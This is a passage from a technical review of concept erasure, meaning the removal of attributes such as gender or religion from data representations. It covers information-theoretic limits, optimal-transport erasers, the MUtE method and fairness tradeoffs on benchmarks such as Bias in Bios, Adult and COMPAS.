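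This argument proves the functional representation lemma, a standard result in information theory. For any A and X, there is a variable Z, independent of A, such that A and Z together determine X. In general, generating Z requires knowing both X and A, because A determines which stick to use. When the groups are disjoint, X already identifies the stick, so an eraser that sees only X can generate Z. Zamani and colleagues use the lemma this way, and they show that the best eraser keeps exactly H(X|A) + ε bits, even when the groups are unequal.

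The lemma also answers the open question about Q, at least when the only goal is to keep bits. A coupling with Q can never have less entropy than Q, so J(Q) is at most zero. It equals zero when every coupling has exactly the entropy of Q, which the stick construction achieves. The construction requires neither a search nor an approximation to the minimum-entropy coupling. It needs at most |X| − |A| + 1 outputs, which is 49,999 for a vocabulary of 50,000 words in two groups.

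Randomness adds noise to the output, though. In the example, Z has 1.36 bits of entropy, but only 0.73 of them are about X. The guarantee also covers only one output per input. Suppose someone submits the same text twice and the eraser makes a fresh random choice each time. If the outputs are z1 and z2, the representation must have been x3, which reveals the group. The eraser therefore has to make the random choice once for each input and reuse it.

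### When the groups overlap

The stick construction depends on being able to identify the group from X. Saillenfest objects that continuous, high-dimensional representations inevitably overlap between groups, so even the best classifier makes some errors. An eraser may then be unable to reach the ceiling, as in the noisy examples of the previous section.

In *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) worked out when an eraser can reach the ceiling. They proved that any representation shared by several groups must have the same probability in each. If a vector represents 1% of the women's essays and 2% of the men's, no eraser can reach the ceiling. The condition concerns only how X is distributed within each group, so the groups' relative sizes don't matter.

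This condition is also sufficient with two groups, but not with three. Their counterexample has three groups and three representations. Each group uses a different pair of representations, each with probability ½. Every representation therefore has the same probability in both groups that use it, yet no eraser reaches the ceiling. Deciding whether any eraser can reach it is NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of groups.

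For two groups, Coban and colleagues also show that an eraser that sees both X and A must lose exactly r · H(A) of information. Here r is the total variation distance between the groups, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical groups and 1 for disjoint ones, so the loss for disjoint groups is H(A), as before.

In the two-value example from the previous section, I(X;A) was only 0.28 bits, but an eraser given only X lost the full bit, and one also given A lost 0.6 bits. The total variation distance between the two groups is 0.6, so no eraser with access to A can lose less.

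A more general guarantee exists for concepts with many values. A theorem in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) implies that an eraser with access to A can always get within log₂(I(X;A) + 1) + 4 bits of the ceiling. If X and A share 20 bits, the shortfall is at most 8.4 bits. The formula is no use for a two-valued concept, because it allows a shortfall of up to five bits and the total loss never exceeds one.

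### The experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their eraser on synthetic data that satisfied all five assumptions. They placed random points in three-dimensional space, gave each of two groups its own set of points, and drew 10,000 representations from each group. The groups had matching distributions in two settings, uniform in one and Gaussian in the other, and differing distributions in another.

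To estimate how much information survived, they trained one classifier to predict the group from Z and another to predict which of the original points Z came from. Each classifier's performance gives an estimate in bits, called V-information, which is a lower bound on the true mutual information. They compared their method with five others. INLP and LEACE aim to hide the concept from linear classifiers, while FaRM and KRaM use neural networks to hide it from nonlinear ones as well. DCA, by Huang and El Gamal, tries to solve the funnel problem directly by optimising approximations to the mutual-information terms.

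INLP, LEACE and DCA kept a lot of information about X but leaked a lot about the group. FaRM and KRaM hid the group but lost much of the rest. The new eraser leaked nothing measurable, and with matching groups it reached the ceiling. With unequal groups it still erased the concept but fell short of the ceiling, and Bayesian optimisation improved it only slightly. The slides for the paper mark two values on this plot, 1.59 and 1.62, which would fit a small gain. The paper describes the shortfall as expected, but the groups were disjoint, so a random eraser with enough outputs could have closed the gap.

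The two experiments on real embeddings are harder to compare with the theory. One erased gender from GloVe word embeddings. The other erased religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments in the Jigsaw dataset about Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and other religious groups. Each OpenAI embedding has 3,072 numbers. Mutual information is difficult to estimate for such long vectors, so the researchers trained a neural network to reconstruct X from Z and reported its mean squared error. This error measures how well a particular network can recover the vectors, but not how many bits survive, so we can't use it to tell how close the eraser came to the ceiling.

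On both datasets, the new method leaked considerably less than every baseline, and its reconstruction error was similar to that of FaRM, KRaM and DCA. Bayesian optimisation reduced the leakage slightly further for GloVe. For the religion data, it did not improve on using one group's own distribution as Q. The researchers expected this because Bayesian optimisation works poorly in thousands of dimensions.

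They also used the erased comment embeddings to predict how toxic each comment was. The predictions depended much less on religion than before, and their error rose only a little. Fair predictions don't require perfect erasure, so this result supports the method's practical value more than its theoretical guarantee.

That guarantee depends on knowing the probability of each representation in each group. The researchers set these probabilities themselves in the synthetic experiments, but for real embeddings they had to estimate them by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each observed vector and adds up the bumps. They suggest that utility drops slightly because the exact distributions are unknown, but not knowing them also weakens the erasure.

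For example, suppose the three-output eraser was built using an estimate of (0.9, 0.1) for the second group's probabilities, but the true values are (0.8, 0.2). The second group then produces the three outputs with probabilities 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, while the first produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Z leaks about 0.014 bits about the group, and someone who sees Z can guess the group correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%.

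The eraser cannot make an estimation error larger, so if the estimate for a group is off by δ in total variation distance, the group's output distribution is off by at most δ. With two equally common groups, a reader's accuracy can therefore exceed 50% by at most half the sum of the two errors, which is exactly the five points in this example. In 3,072 dimensions, however, δ is unknown and likely to be large, because even a big dataset leaves almost all of the space empty. Saillenfest similarly criticises density estimation and Bayesian optimisation over finite sets of representations for scaling poorly to high-dimensional data. For the real embeddings, the evidence that the concept is gone is therefore that particular classifiers failed to find it, and V-information can only underestimate what a stronger reader would recover.

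## Does keeping the most information keep the representation usable?

The ceiling H(X|A) limits how many bits an eraser can keep, regardless of what those bits mean. An eraser can therefore reach the ceiling and keep nothing a task can use, even when another eraser that reaches it keeps everything the task needs.

### Equal bits, unequal use

The square of four points in the first section allowed two such erasers. Each point corresponds to two independent fair bits, the concept A (left or right) and a task label Y (bottom or top). For example, A could be a reviewer's gender and Y whether the review is positive.

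Merging points at the same height gives Z = Y. Merging points on the same diagonal gives Z = A xor Y, which is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

| A | Y | Z = Y | Z = A xor Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both erasures are perfect and keep the maximum of 1 bit. Z = Y always gives the task label, but Z = A xor Y is no more useful for predicting it than a constant output, which keeps no bits.

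The surviving bit, A xor Y, shows whether A and Y agree, so anyone who knows Y can work out A exactly. In symbols, I(Z;A) = 0 but I(Z;A|Y) = 1. A one-time pad encrypts messages in the same way, with A as the message and Y as the key. Perfect erasure therefore protects the concept only from someone who has no evidence besides Z.

Many people who use erased vectors also have other evidence. A company that trains a classifier on them, for instance, has the labels. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) distinguishes between making the erased data independent of A and making the erased data and the labels jointly independent of A. In the two-bit example, Z = A xor Y and Y are each independent of A, but the pair is not. Joint independence prevents any model trained on the pair from learning about A. It also reduces accuracy more, and the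 paper's method alters the labels as well as the representations.

A reader who already knows Y learns nothing new from the release Z = Y, but a reader who holds A xor Y can combine it with Z to recover A. Suppose a supplier sends Y to one customer and A xor Y to another for different tasks. Each customer receives a perfect erasure, but together they can recover A for every record. A supplier that releases several erased versions of the same data must therefore check whether A can be recovered from them in combination.

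### Why so many erasers tie

To keep as much information as possible, a perfect eraser must give each member of a group a different output, but it can pair members of one group with members of the other in any way, with each pair sharing an output. Two groups of ten equally likely representations can be paired in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways, and each pairing gives a perfect eraser that keeps the same number of bits.

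*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that the maps are not unique, and for uniform groups it allows any random one-to-one map. Its synthetic experiments could not have revealed a bad pairing, because the classifier that measured utility treated each original point as a separate category. A xor Y also meets Simai and colleagues' criterion that a decoder can rebuild X from Z and A.

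For continuous vectors, there are infinitely many optimal erasers. For example, suppose two equally common groups are each spread evenly over a disc, and the discs don't overlap. An eraser can rotate one disc by any angle and then slide it onto the other. Whichever angle it uses, the groups become identical, and anyone who knows a point's group can undo the move. But the angle affects how well Z predicts other properties, such as whether a point was in the upper or lower half of its original disc. If Y is that property, Z predicts Y perfectly when there is no rotation. The best possible accuracy falls to 75% at 90 degrees and 50% at 180 degrees, where every upper point shares an output with a lower point from the other group.

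Data on X and A alone cannot determine which angle is right, because every angle meets the same conditions. Choosing one requires a further assumption about what to preserve. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, restrict the eraser to one orthogonal projection applied to every vector. This projection cannot rotate one group relative to another, but it has to discard whole dimensions to make the groups match.

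### Moving the vectors as little as possible

If nearby vectors have similar meanings, an eraser should move each vector as little as possible. We measure this movement by the average squared distance between X and Z, and we assume the eraser has access to A, as it always does when the groups are disjoint.

The squared Wasserstein distance W²(P, Q) is the lowest average squared distance by which the points of distribution P must move to form distribution Q. Perfect erasure gives every group the same output distribution Q. If Pₐ is the distribution of X in group a, moving that group costs at least W²(Pₐ, Q), so the total cost is at least

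Σ p(a) W²(Pₐ, Q).

The Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average for distributions, is the distribution Q that minimises this sum. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) shows that moving each group to the barycentre by optimal transport achieves the bound. Xu and Strohmer prove a more general result about predicting any quantity from X and A when the prediction must be independent of A. If that quantity is X itself, the result gives the smallest change to X that erasure requires.

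In one dimension, the erasure that changes the values least matches the groups by rank. It pairs the 90th percentile of one group with the 90th percentile of the other, and replaces both with their weighted average. This is the stick construction from the previous section, with each stick's segments arranged in numerical order. In an example from Xu and Strohmer, one group has the values 1 and 4 and the other has 2 and 3. Matching by rank pairs 1 with 2 and 4 with 3, which gives outputs of 1.5 and 3.5 and a mean squared change of 0.25. Pairing 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 would keep the same number of bits, but the mean squared change would be 1.

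If two equally common groups differ only in their means, which are +1 and −1, their barycentre has the same shape and a mean of 0. Every point moves by 1 to reach it, so the mean squared distance moved is 1. For any two groups, this quantity is p(a₀)p(a₁)W²(P₀, P₁), which here is ¼ × 4 = 1.

Differences in spread increase the mean squared distance that members of the groups move. If the groups are bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the squared Wasserstein distance between them is 2² for the means plus 2² for the spreads, and the mean squared movement doubles to 2. Group sizes also matter. If the spreads are equal but the group at +1 makes up 90% of the population, the barycentre has a mean of 0.8 and the mean squared movement falls to 0.36. Members of the majority then move by 0.2 and members of the minority by 1.8, nine times as far.

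Moving representations only a short distance can limit the damage to a task. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) bounds the extra classification error by 2√2 · K · √(transport cost), where K is the fastest rate at which the probability of a positive label changes with distance within a group. If K is 0.05 and the transport cost is 1, the error rises by at most about 14 percentage points.

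The theorem as stated is missing a condition. If the task label is the concept itself, the probability of a positive label is constant within each group, so K can be arbitrarily small and the bound shrinks to zero, even though a classifier that sees only Z can do no better than guess. The bound holds if the label depends on X in the same way in both groups, or if the classifier also knows the group.

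Choosing the smallest movement also relies on the network's geometry. If the two-bit example has coordinates A and Y, the perfect erasure that moves the points least keeps Y. If a network instead stored the same four cases with coordinates A and A xor Y, the smallest movement would keep A xor Y and lose the information needed for the task.

Xu and Strohmer claimed in 2022 that every other perfectly erased version of X can be computed from the barycentre version. The two discs are a counterexample, because computing the rotated output from the unrotated one requires knowing the group. Their 2025 paper, *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, makes a narrower claim about utility measured within each group. By that measure, Y and A xor Y are equally good.

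Moving points only a little can also make a concept look approximately erased when it is not. Xu and Strohmer prove that moving every point part of the way to the barycentre reduces the Wasserstein distance between groups by a given amount with the least movement. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a similar tradeoff for a model's predictions. Leaving a quarter of the original unfairness in place reduces the added error to a quarter of what it would be if all the unfairness were removed.

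But del Barrio and colleagues show that moving every point only part of the way may hide nothing. Suppose each group is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the intervals' centres are 10 apart. After every point has moved 90% of the way, the intervals still don't overlap, so a reader can identify every point's group. Del Barrio and colleagues instead propose moving a random 90% of the points all the way and leaving the rest where they are. If the groups are equally common, a reader's accuracy is then at most 55%.

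The barycentre is hard to compute in high dimensions, so Xu and Strohmer approximate it by matching only the groups' means and covariances. This is exact for Gaussian groups but can leave other differences readable. Del Barrio and colleagues found that, with finite samples and groups of different sizes, giving each point a single output, the average of its matches, does not make the two groups' outputs the same. They instead split each point across several outputs, much as the random erasers of the previous section do.

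### Pairing each input with its counterfactual

Another remedy is to pair inputs by meaning, matching each text with its counterfactual. This is the text as it would have been if only the concept had differed, such as the same biography with "she" in place of "he". An eraser that maps both texts to the same output can keep everything they have in common.

Saillenfest shows that every optimal eraser of a certain kind already implies a set of counterfactuals. Such an eraser applies an invertible map fₐ to each group a, so that all groups end up with the same distribution. Taking a vector x from group a through its own map, and then backwards through the map of group b, gives

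x′ = f_b⁻¹(fₐ(x)).

The vectors x′ follow the distribution of group b, and each x′ has the same erased representation as its x. In the review example, the eraser Z = Y pairs a woman's positive review with a man's positive review, while A xor Y pairs it with a man's negative review. Both sets of counterfactuals have the right distribution, but only Z = Y changes the gender and nothing else.

Someone who knows roughly what the true counterfactuals look like can therefore choose between erasers that the bits cannot separate. In text embeddings, changing a concept often shifts the vector by a roughly constant amount. Saillenfest's method MUtE, short for Maximum Utility-preserving Erasure, favours pairs that differ by such a shift. It works in rounds:

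1. Apply the same rotation to all vectors, whatever their group.
2. Within each group, replace each coordinate's value with its percentile, and then replace the percentile with the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Repeat with a new rotation. The main experiments used between 70 and 150 rounds.

The second step is the rank matching described above, with a normal distribution as the target instead of the barycentre. As each vector goes through its own group's maps, all groups gradually approach the same Gaussian cloud. The first round moves each group's median to zero, so it mainly shifts the counterfactuals by the difference between the groups' centres. If the groups are exact shifted copies of each other, this round aligns them completely and gives the same pairs as the smallest movement would. Otherwise, later rounds vary the shift between vectors to make the distributions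 match, without checking that the pairs still match in meaning. MUtE handles one discrete concept at a time, so it can't treat age as a continuous variable or erase several concepts jointly.

MUtE's maps depend on the group, which the eraser has to infer from X. Saillenfest fits the maps using the true labels but uses a classifier to choose each vector's map. When groups overlap, the classifier chooses the wrong map for some vectors.

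If the two groups with means of +1 and −1 are both bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier uses the sign of x and is right 84% of the time. Shifting each value once based on the classifier's predictions lowers every positive value by 1 and raises every negative value by 1. The sign of the result still identifies the group 64% of the time, even though these are exactly the right shifts for the two groups.

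Further rounds can remove some of this leakage. In a two-dimensional test by Saillenfest, a probe initially identified the group 81% of the time, and its accuracy fell to chance after 20 rounds. But the misrouted points still received bad counterfactuals, which moved in roughly the opposite direction to the correct ones.

Saillenfest also derives a formula in which each round's progress towards a Gaussian equals the progress under perfect routing minus a penalty for misrouted points. The penalty becomes infinite if a point goes to a group whose estimated density at that point is zero, so MUtE keeps its density estimates at or above 10⁻¹⁰. This keeps the penalty finite but does not guarantee that the groups match. The derivation also assumes that no two members of the same group have the same output, which misrouting can violate. In the bell-curve example, members of one group at 0.5 and −1.5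 both move to −0.5. The formula helps explain the algorithm's settings, but it doesn't bound the leakage.

On real embeddings, a small neural network predicted the erased concept with 53.2% accuracy for gender in biographies and 50.2% for race in tweets. Saillenfest considers both equivalent to always guessing the larger group. The eraser's training stops when a validation probe reaches that level, so these results don't show what a stronger probe could recover. The table compares the information that survived with the results of FaRM and KRaM, the neural-network erasers tested in the previous section.

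| Test | Original | MUtE | FaRM | KRaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of word similarity, gender erased | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Share of each word's nearest neighbours kept, gender erased | 100% | 19% | 13% | 10% |
| Accuracy at predicting occupation from biographies, gender erased | 80.0% | 70.2% | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy at predicting sentiment from tweets, race erased | 75.8% | 71.0% | 73.3% | 73.1% |

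MUtE preserved the word-similarity scores but changed about four-fifths of the nearest neighbours, which would matter for search. It kept far more accuracy than the other methods on occupations, but less on sentiment. For biographies, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their occupation fell from 0.164 to 0.091 with MUtE. FaRM and KRaM reduced it further, to 0.082 and 0.056.

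Saillenfest also trained an occupation classifier on 50,000 original vectors and their 50,000 counterfactuals, without erasing anything. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.171 to 0.105. This achieved much of the fairness benefit of erasure with less than a quarter of the accuracy loss, but the classifier's input vectors still contain gender information.

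The most direct test of the pairing turned counterfactual vectors back into text. Saillenfest switched the gender in the embeddings of 628 short biographies and decoded the results with an existing method. Saillenfest then compared the decoded texts with the true counterfactuals, which came from a simple rule that swaps gendered words. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the two matches, on a scale from 0 to 100.

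| Source of the counterfactual vector | Gendered words that match the new gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the true counterfactual text | 98% | 79 |
| Shift by the difference in group means | 46% | 61 |
| Linear optimal transport | 65% | 60 |
| MUtE, given the true gender | 85% | 33 |

Saillenfest attributes the two linear methods' higher BLEU scores to their changing too little, and they did leave many gendered words unchanged. But MUtE also changed details unrelated to gender. One biography described a man who had studied at a college in Pennsylvania and then earned a doctorate at the University of South Carolina. In the female version, MUtE moved the same college to South Carolina and the doctorate to Pennsylvania. Routing errors cannot explain this, because this version of MUtE used the true labels. Decoding errors can explain only part of MUtE's low score, since the same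 decoder reached 79 on the true counterfactuals.

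## What does erasure cost a task that is correlated with the concept?

In the review example, the task label Y (positive or negative) was independent of the concept A (the reviewer's gender), so an eraser could hide A completely and keep Y. When Y is correlated with A, no eraser can do both, because Y itself contains information about A.

### A minimum for the two groups' errors

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved a limit for yes-or-no tasks with two groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label. If the representation Z is independent of group membership A, any classifier that uses only Z has error rates on the two groups that add up to at least the gap between their base rates.

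The proof is short. Call the base rates b₀ and b₁. Z has the same distribution in both groups, so the classifier gives a positive answer to the same share r of each. In group a, this share can differ from the base rate only through mistakes, so the error rate is at least |bₐ − r|. Therefore

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − r| + |r − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

Suppose that 80% of one group of loan applicants would repay and 20% of the other would. For any classifier that uses the erased representation, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 60%, so at least one group has an error rate of 30% or more. The proof requires only that both groups are approved at the same rate, so a bank that does this without erasing anything faces the same minimum.

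If X determines both the group and the label, an eraser can reach this minimum. It uses the stick construction that reached the ceiling for unequal groups, with the positive labels placed first on each stick:

| Output | Share of each group | Label in the first group | Label in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 20% | positive | positive |
| z2 | 60% | positive | negative |
| z3 | 20% | negative | negative |

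A classifier can always be right on z1 and z3. On z2, it would have to know the group to know the label. If the bank approves everyone with z2, it makes no errors in the first group and misclassifies 60% of the second. If it rejects them all, the two error rates swap. If it tosses a coin for each of them, the error rate is 30% in both groups.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage. If the first group makes up 90% of applicants, approving everyone with z2 gives an overall error rate of only 6%, but all the errors are on minority applicants.

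The unavoidable loss in task performance depends on the gap between the base rates. If they are equal, the unavoidable loss is zero, although a badly chosen eraser can still ruin performance, as A xor Y did. If the label and the concept coincide, the base rates are 1 and 0, every case falls under z2, and Z is useless for the task.

The same proof works for tasks with many classes if we replace the gap with the total variation distance between the groups' label distributions. In each group, the distance between the predicted and true label distributions is at most the error rate. Perfect erasure makes the predicted distribution the same in both groups, so by the triangle inequality their error rates must add up to at least the distance between their true label distributions. For more than two groups, Zhao and Gordon (2022) compute the limit with a linear program in the journal version of their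 paper. The program finds a kind of average of the groups' label distributions, like the barycentre in the previous section but with total variation as the distance.

### The limit for gender and occupation

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that has become a standard benchmark for erasing gender from text. The dataset contains 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, with each person's gender inferred from the pronouns. The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation.

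*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) gives the number of men and women in each occupation for the training data, which contains 138,780 men and 118,698 women. Some of the differences are large:

| Occupation | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 30.4% | 29.2% |
| Attorney | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| Surgeon | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Software engineer | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Psychologist | 3.3% | 6.2% |
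| Model | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Nurse | 0.8% | 9.4% |

Across all 28 occupations, the total variation distance between the distributions for men and women is 0.227. If Z is independent of gender, the error rates for men and women add up to at least 0.227, so at least one exceeds 11%. Counts in *Balancing the Scales* (2024) for the training and test data together give a distance of 0.231.

Women make up 46.1% of the training data, so the overall error rate is at least 0.461 × 0.227, or 10.5%, which limits accuracy to 89.5%. To reach that accuracy, a classifier would have to assign occupations to women at the rates found among men. It would label fewer than 1% of women as nurses, so it would miss more than 90% of the female nurses.

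Real classifiers are well below this limit. In Saillenfest's test on biographies, accuracy was only 80% before erasure and fell by almost ten points after it, so the limit alone does not explain the drop. The drop may still have been unavoidable, because a classifier that already makes mistakes for other reasons may lose accuracy when its predictions have to become independent of gender.

### The same conflict in bits

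In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) assume that the input X determines both the concept A and the label Y. They plot every possible representation Z as a point, with I(Z;Y) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;A) on the vertical axis. These points form the feasible region. The ideal is the bottom right corner, where Z keeps all H(Y) bits of information about the label and none about the concept. If A and Y are correlated, no Z can reach that corner.

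Two points on the edge of the region show how close an eraser can get. The first is the best that perfect erasure can do. For a two-valued concept and label, with Δ as the gap between the base rates,

maximum I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − Δ · H(A).

In the loan example, the label and the group are identical in the share Δ of cases that fall under z2, so hiding the group leaves H(A) bits of uncertainty about the label in those cases. With equally common groups, perfect erasure keeps 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits. The loss is smaller if the groups are unequal, because a guess that suits the majority is usually right. With a 90/10 split, the loss is 0.28 bits instead of 0.6.

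The second point is the least leakage possible if Z must keep all the information about the label. This minimum is I(A;Y), and Z = Y achieves it. In the loan example with equal groups, it is 0.28 bits.

An eraser can also pick one of two methods at random for each input and include its choice in the output, so every point on the line between two feasible points is also feasible. Using the perfect eraser half the time and Z = Y the other half keeps 0.7 bits about the label and leaks 0.14 bits about the concept. Some erasers may do better than this line, since Zhao, Dan and colleagues did not find the exact frontier for classification.

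Leakage helps preserve more information here than it did when the goal was to preserve X as a whole, where each leaked bit allowed one extra bit about X to survive. Moving from the perfect eraser to Z = Y leaks 0.28 bits and gains 0.6 bits about the label. The two results are compatible because the perfect eraser already keeps 0.72 bits about X but only 0.4 bits about the label.

The minimum error similarly falls when erasure is incomplete. Zhao and Gordon show that if the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z is d, the groups' error rates add up to at least |b₀ − b₁| − d. In the loan example, d = 0.2 lowers this minimum from 0.6 to 0.4. If the groups are equally common, someone who sees Z can then guess the group correctly 60% of the time. The minimum reaches zero at d = 0.6, where Z can be the label itself and the group can be guessed correctly 80% of the time.

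For numerical labels and concepts, Zhao, Dan and colleagues measure variance instead of bits. Suppose that A and Y have correlation ρ, and that Z does not help to predict the average value of A. This is a weaker condition than independence, but Z can still explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in Y. If Z is allowed to explain a share α of the variance in A, with α no greater than ρ², the limit rises to

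(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α)².

With ρ = 0.6, the limit is 64% when Z explains none of the variance in A (α = 0) and 73% when it explains 1%. The first small amount of leakage therefore raises the limit far more than later increases of the same size. An eraser can reach these limits if the features are Gaussian.

Engineers sometimes train a model on data from several sources and erase the source, hoping the model will then work on new sources. Zhao, Dan and colleagues point out that the same limit applies here as when the concept is a personal trait. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, erasing the hospital forces some loss in diagnosing the disease.

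### What the experiments measured

Both papers test their results on the Adult dataset, which contains records of about 45,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, and the concept is gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, so perfect erasure forces the error rates for the two groups to add up to at least 0.197.

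Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict income while an adversary, a second network, tried to predict gender from its last hidden layer. They then increased the weight on defeating the adversary:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
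| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

As the theory suggests, the errors rose when the predictions became more equal, but the experiment doesn't test the limit closely. Even without an adversary, the sum of the errors was more than 0.197. A weight of 5 removed most of the difference in positive predictions and added only 0.02 to the sum. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 0.065 and barely changed the difference. The limit doesn't require that last increase, which more likely came from the difficulty of training against a strong adversary. Similar rates of positive predictions also don't show that the hidden layer is independent of gender.

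Zhao and Gordon also prove that erasing the group brings the two groups' error rates closer if the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. This condition is hard to meet when the base rates differ, because some erased vectors must then be more likely to have a positive label in one group than in the other. In the experiment, the difference between the error rates hardly changed.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues compared four representations of the Adult data:

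| Representation | Bits about income | Bits about gender |
|---|---|---|
| Score from logistic regression | 0.170 | 0.103 |
| Linear representation | 0.171 | 0.109 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 |
| Neural network with an adversary | 0.202 | 0.068 |

By their formulas, perfect erasure could keep 0.628 bits about income, and a representation that kept everything about income could leak as little as 0.037 bits about gender. They conclude that all four representations are suboptimal. However, the formulas assume that X determines income exactly, and census attributes such as age and education do not. Some of the distance from the frontier may therefore be due to the data rather than the methods. The comparison between methods doesn't depend on this assumption, and both neural networks kept more about income and leaked less about gender than the two simpler representations.

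The second experiment used 1,823 records of law students, with undergraduate grades as the label and gender as the concept. The two are only weakly correlated, so erasing gender should remove about 3% of the variance in grades. The limit on explained variance was 0.040, but the four methods reached only 0.013 to 0.022. Here too, the unavoidable loss from erasure was much smaller than the gap between the methods and the limit.

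### If the labels are biased

In all these results, any disagreement with the recorded labels counts as an error. If the labels are unfair, some of the measured loss may not be a real loss. Suppose that half of each group would repay a loan, but past loan officers recorded 80% of the first group and 20% of the second as creditworthy. A classifier that made no mistakes about who would repay would still disagree with at least 30% of the labels in each group, so its measured error rates for the two groups would add up to at least 0.6.

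The theorem gives the same number whether or not the difference in base rates is real, so we need other evidence to tell whether it is. In the earlier example of hospitals that share chest X-rays, the correlation is real because doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube. Errors caused by erasing the tube would therefore be real misdiagnoses. If the labels are biased, erasure equalises how often each group receives a positive prediction, but a classifier trained on those labels may still choose the wrong people within each group.

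The occupations in biographies are mostly facts, so mistaking a surgeon for a nurse is an error. But De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the imbalance between men and women in an occupation may stem from past injustice, and that a classifier used in recruitment can make it worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. A classifier based on which words appear in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women were 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. This harm comes from treating people in the same occupation differently, so preventing it does not require equal numbers of male and female surgeons.

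### Independence given the label

An engineer can instead require the representation Z to be independent of the group A among people with the same label Y. Z = Y meets this condition, so different base rates no longer force a minimum error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) trains a network towards this goal with two adversaries, one for each label, that are trained to predict the group from Z.

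If the condition holds exactly, any classifier that uses Z has the same false positive rate in both groups, and the same false negative rate. The overall error rates can still differ. The difference equals the gap between the groups' base rates times the gap between the false positive and false negative rates. In the loan example, a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30% give overall error rates of 26% and 14% in the two groups.

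If the representation Z only has to be independent of the concept A given the task label Y, it can still reveal the concept through the label. It can leak up to I(A;Y) bits, and a Z that predicts the label perfectly must leak that much. For Bias in Bios, *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, while always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time. This leakage may be acceptable if the aim is fair treatment of people in the same occupation, but not if a hospital has promised to hide the concept. An eraser also needs the labels to enforce conditional independence, so it cannot do this for tasks that nobody has specified yet.

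If a two-valued label has different base rates across groups, a representation Z that is independent of A both overall and given the label contains no information about the label. Independence given the label makes each group's distribution of Z a mixture of the same two distributions, one for each label value. The groups mix them in different proportions because their base rates differ. Overall independence requires these mixtures to be equal, which is possible only if the two distributions are identical.

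Even the conditional requirement is hard to meet for text. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then built a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. A neural network still identified the person's gender 68.2% of the time, so the biographies of men and women in the same occupation differ noticeably.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues tested their method on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the task is to predict reoffending within two years. The base rates in COMPAS are 40.0% for white defendants and 52.9% for Black defendants. On Adult, the method almost eliminated the gap between the groups' error rates, while the gap stayed near 0.12 for the other methods. But it lost a lot of accuracy because it gave both labels equal weight when only about a quarter of the people had the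 higher income. On COMPAS, where the labels are closer to balanced, it lost less accuracy than the other fairness methods. All of the methods lost some accuracy, so removing the theoretical minimum loss did not prevent a loss in practice.

*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a small loss of accuracy on Bias in Bios from training a representation to predict occupation while penalising any dependence on gender within each occupation. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men and women in the same occupation fell from 15.6 to 9.0 percentage points. MUtE reduced this gap by a similar amount but lost far more accuracy. MUtE had a harder task because it tried to remove gender entirely and did not use the occupation labels. When Shi and colleagues trained a new classifier on their representation with no fairness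 penalty, its accuracy was 77.8% and the gap rose only to 9.5 points.

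## Is it enough to remove what a linear classifier can read?

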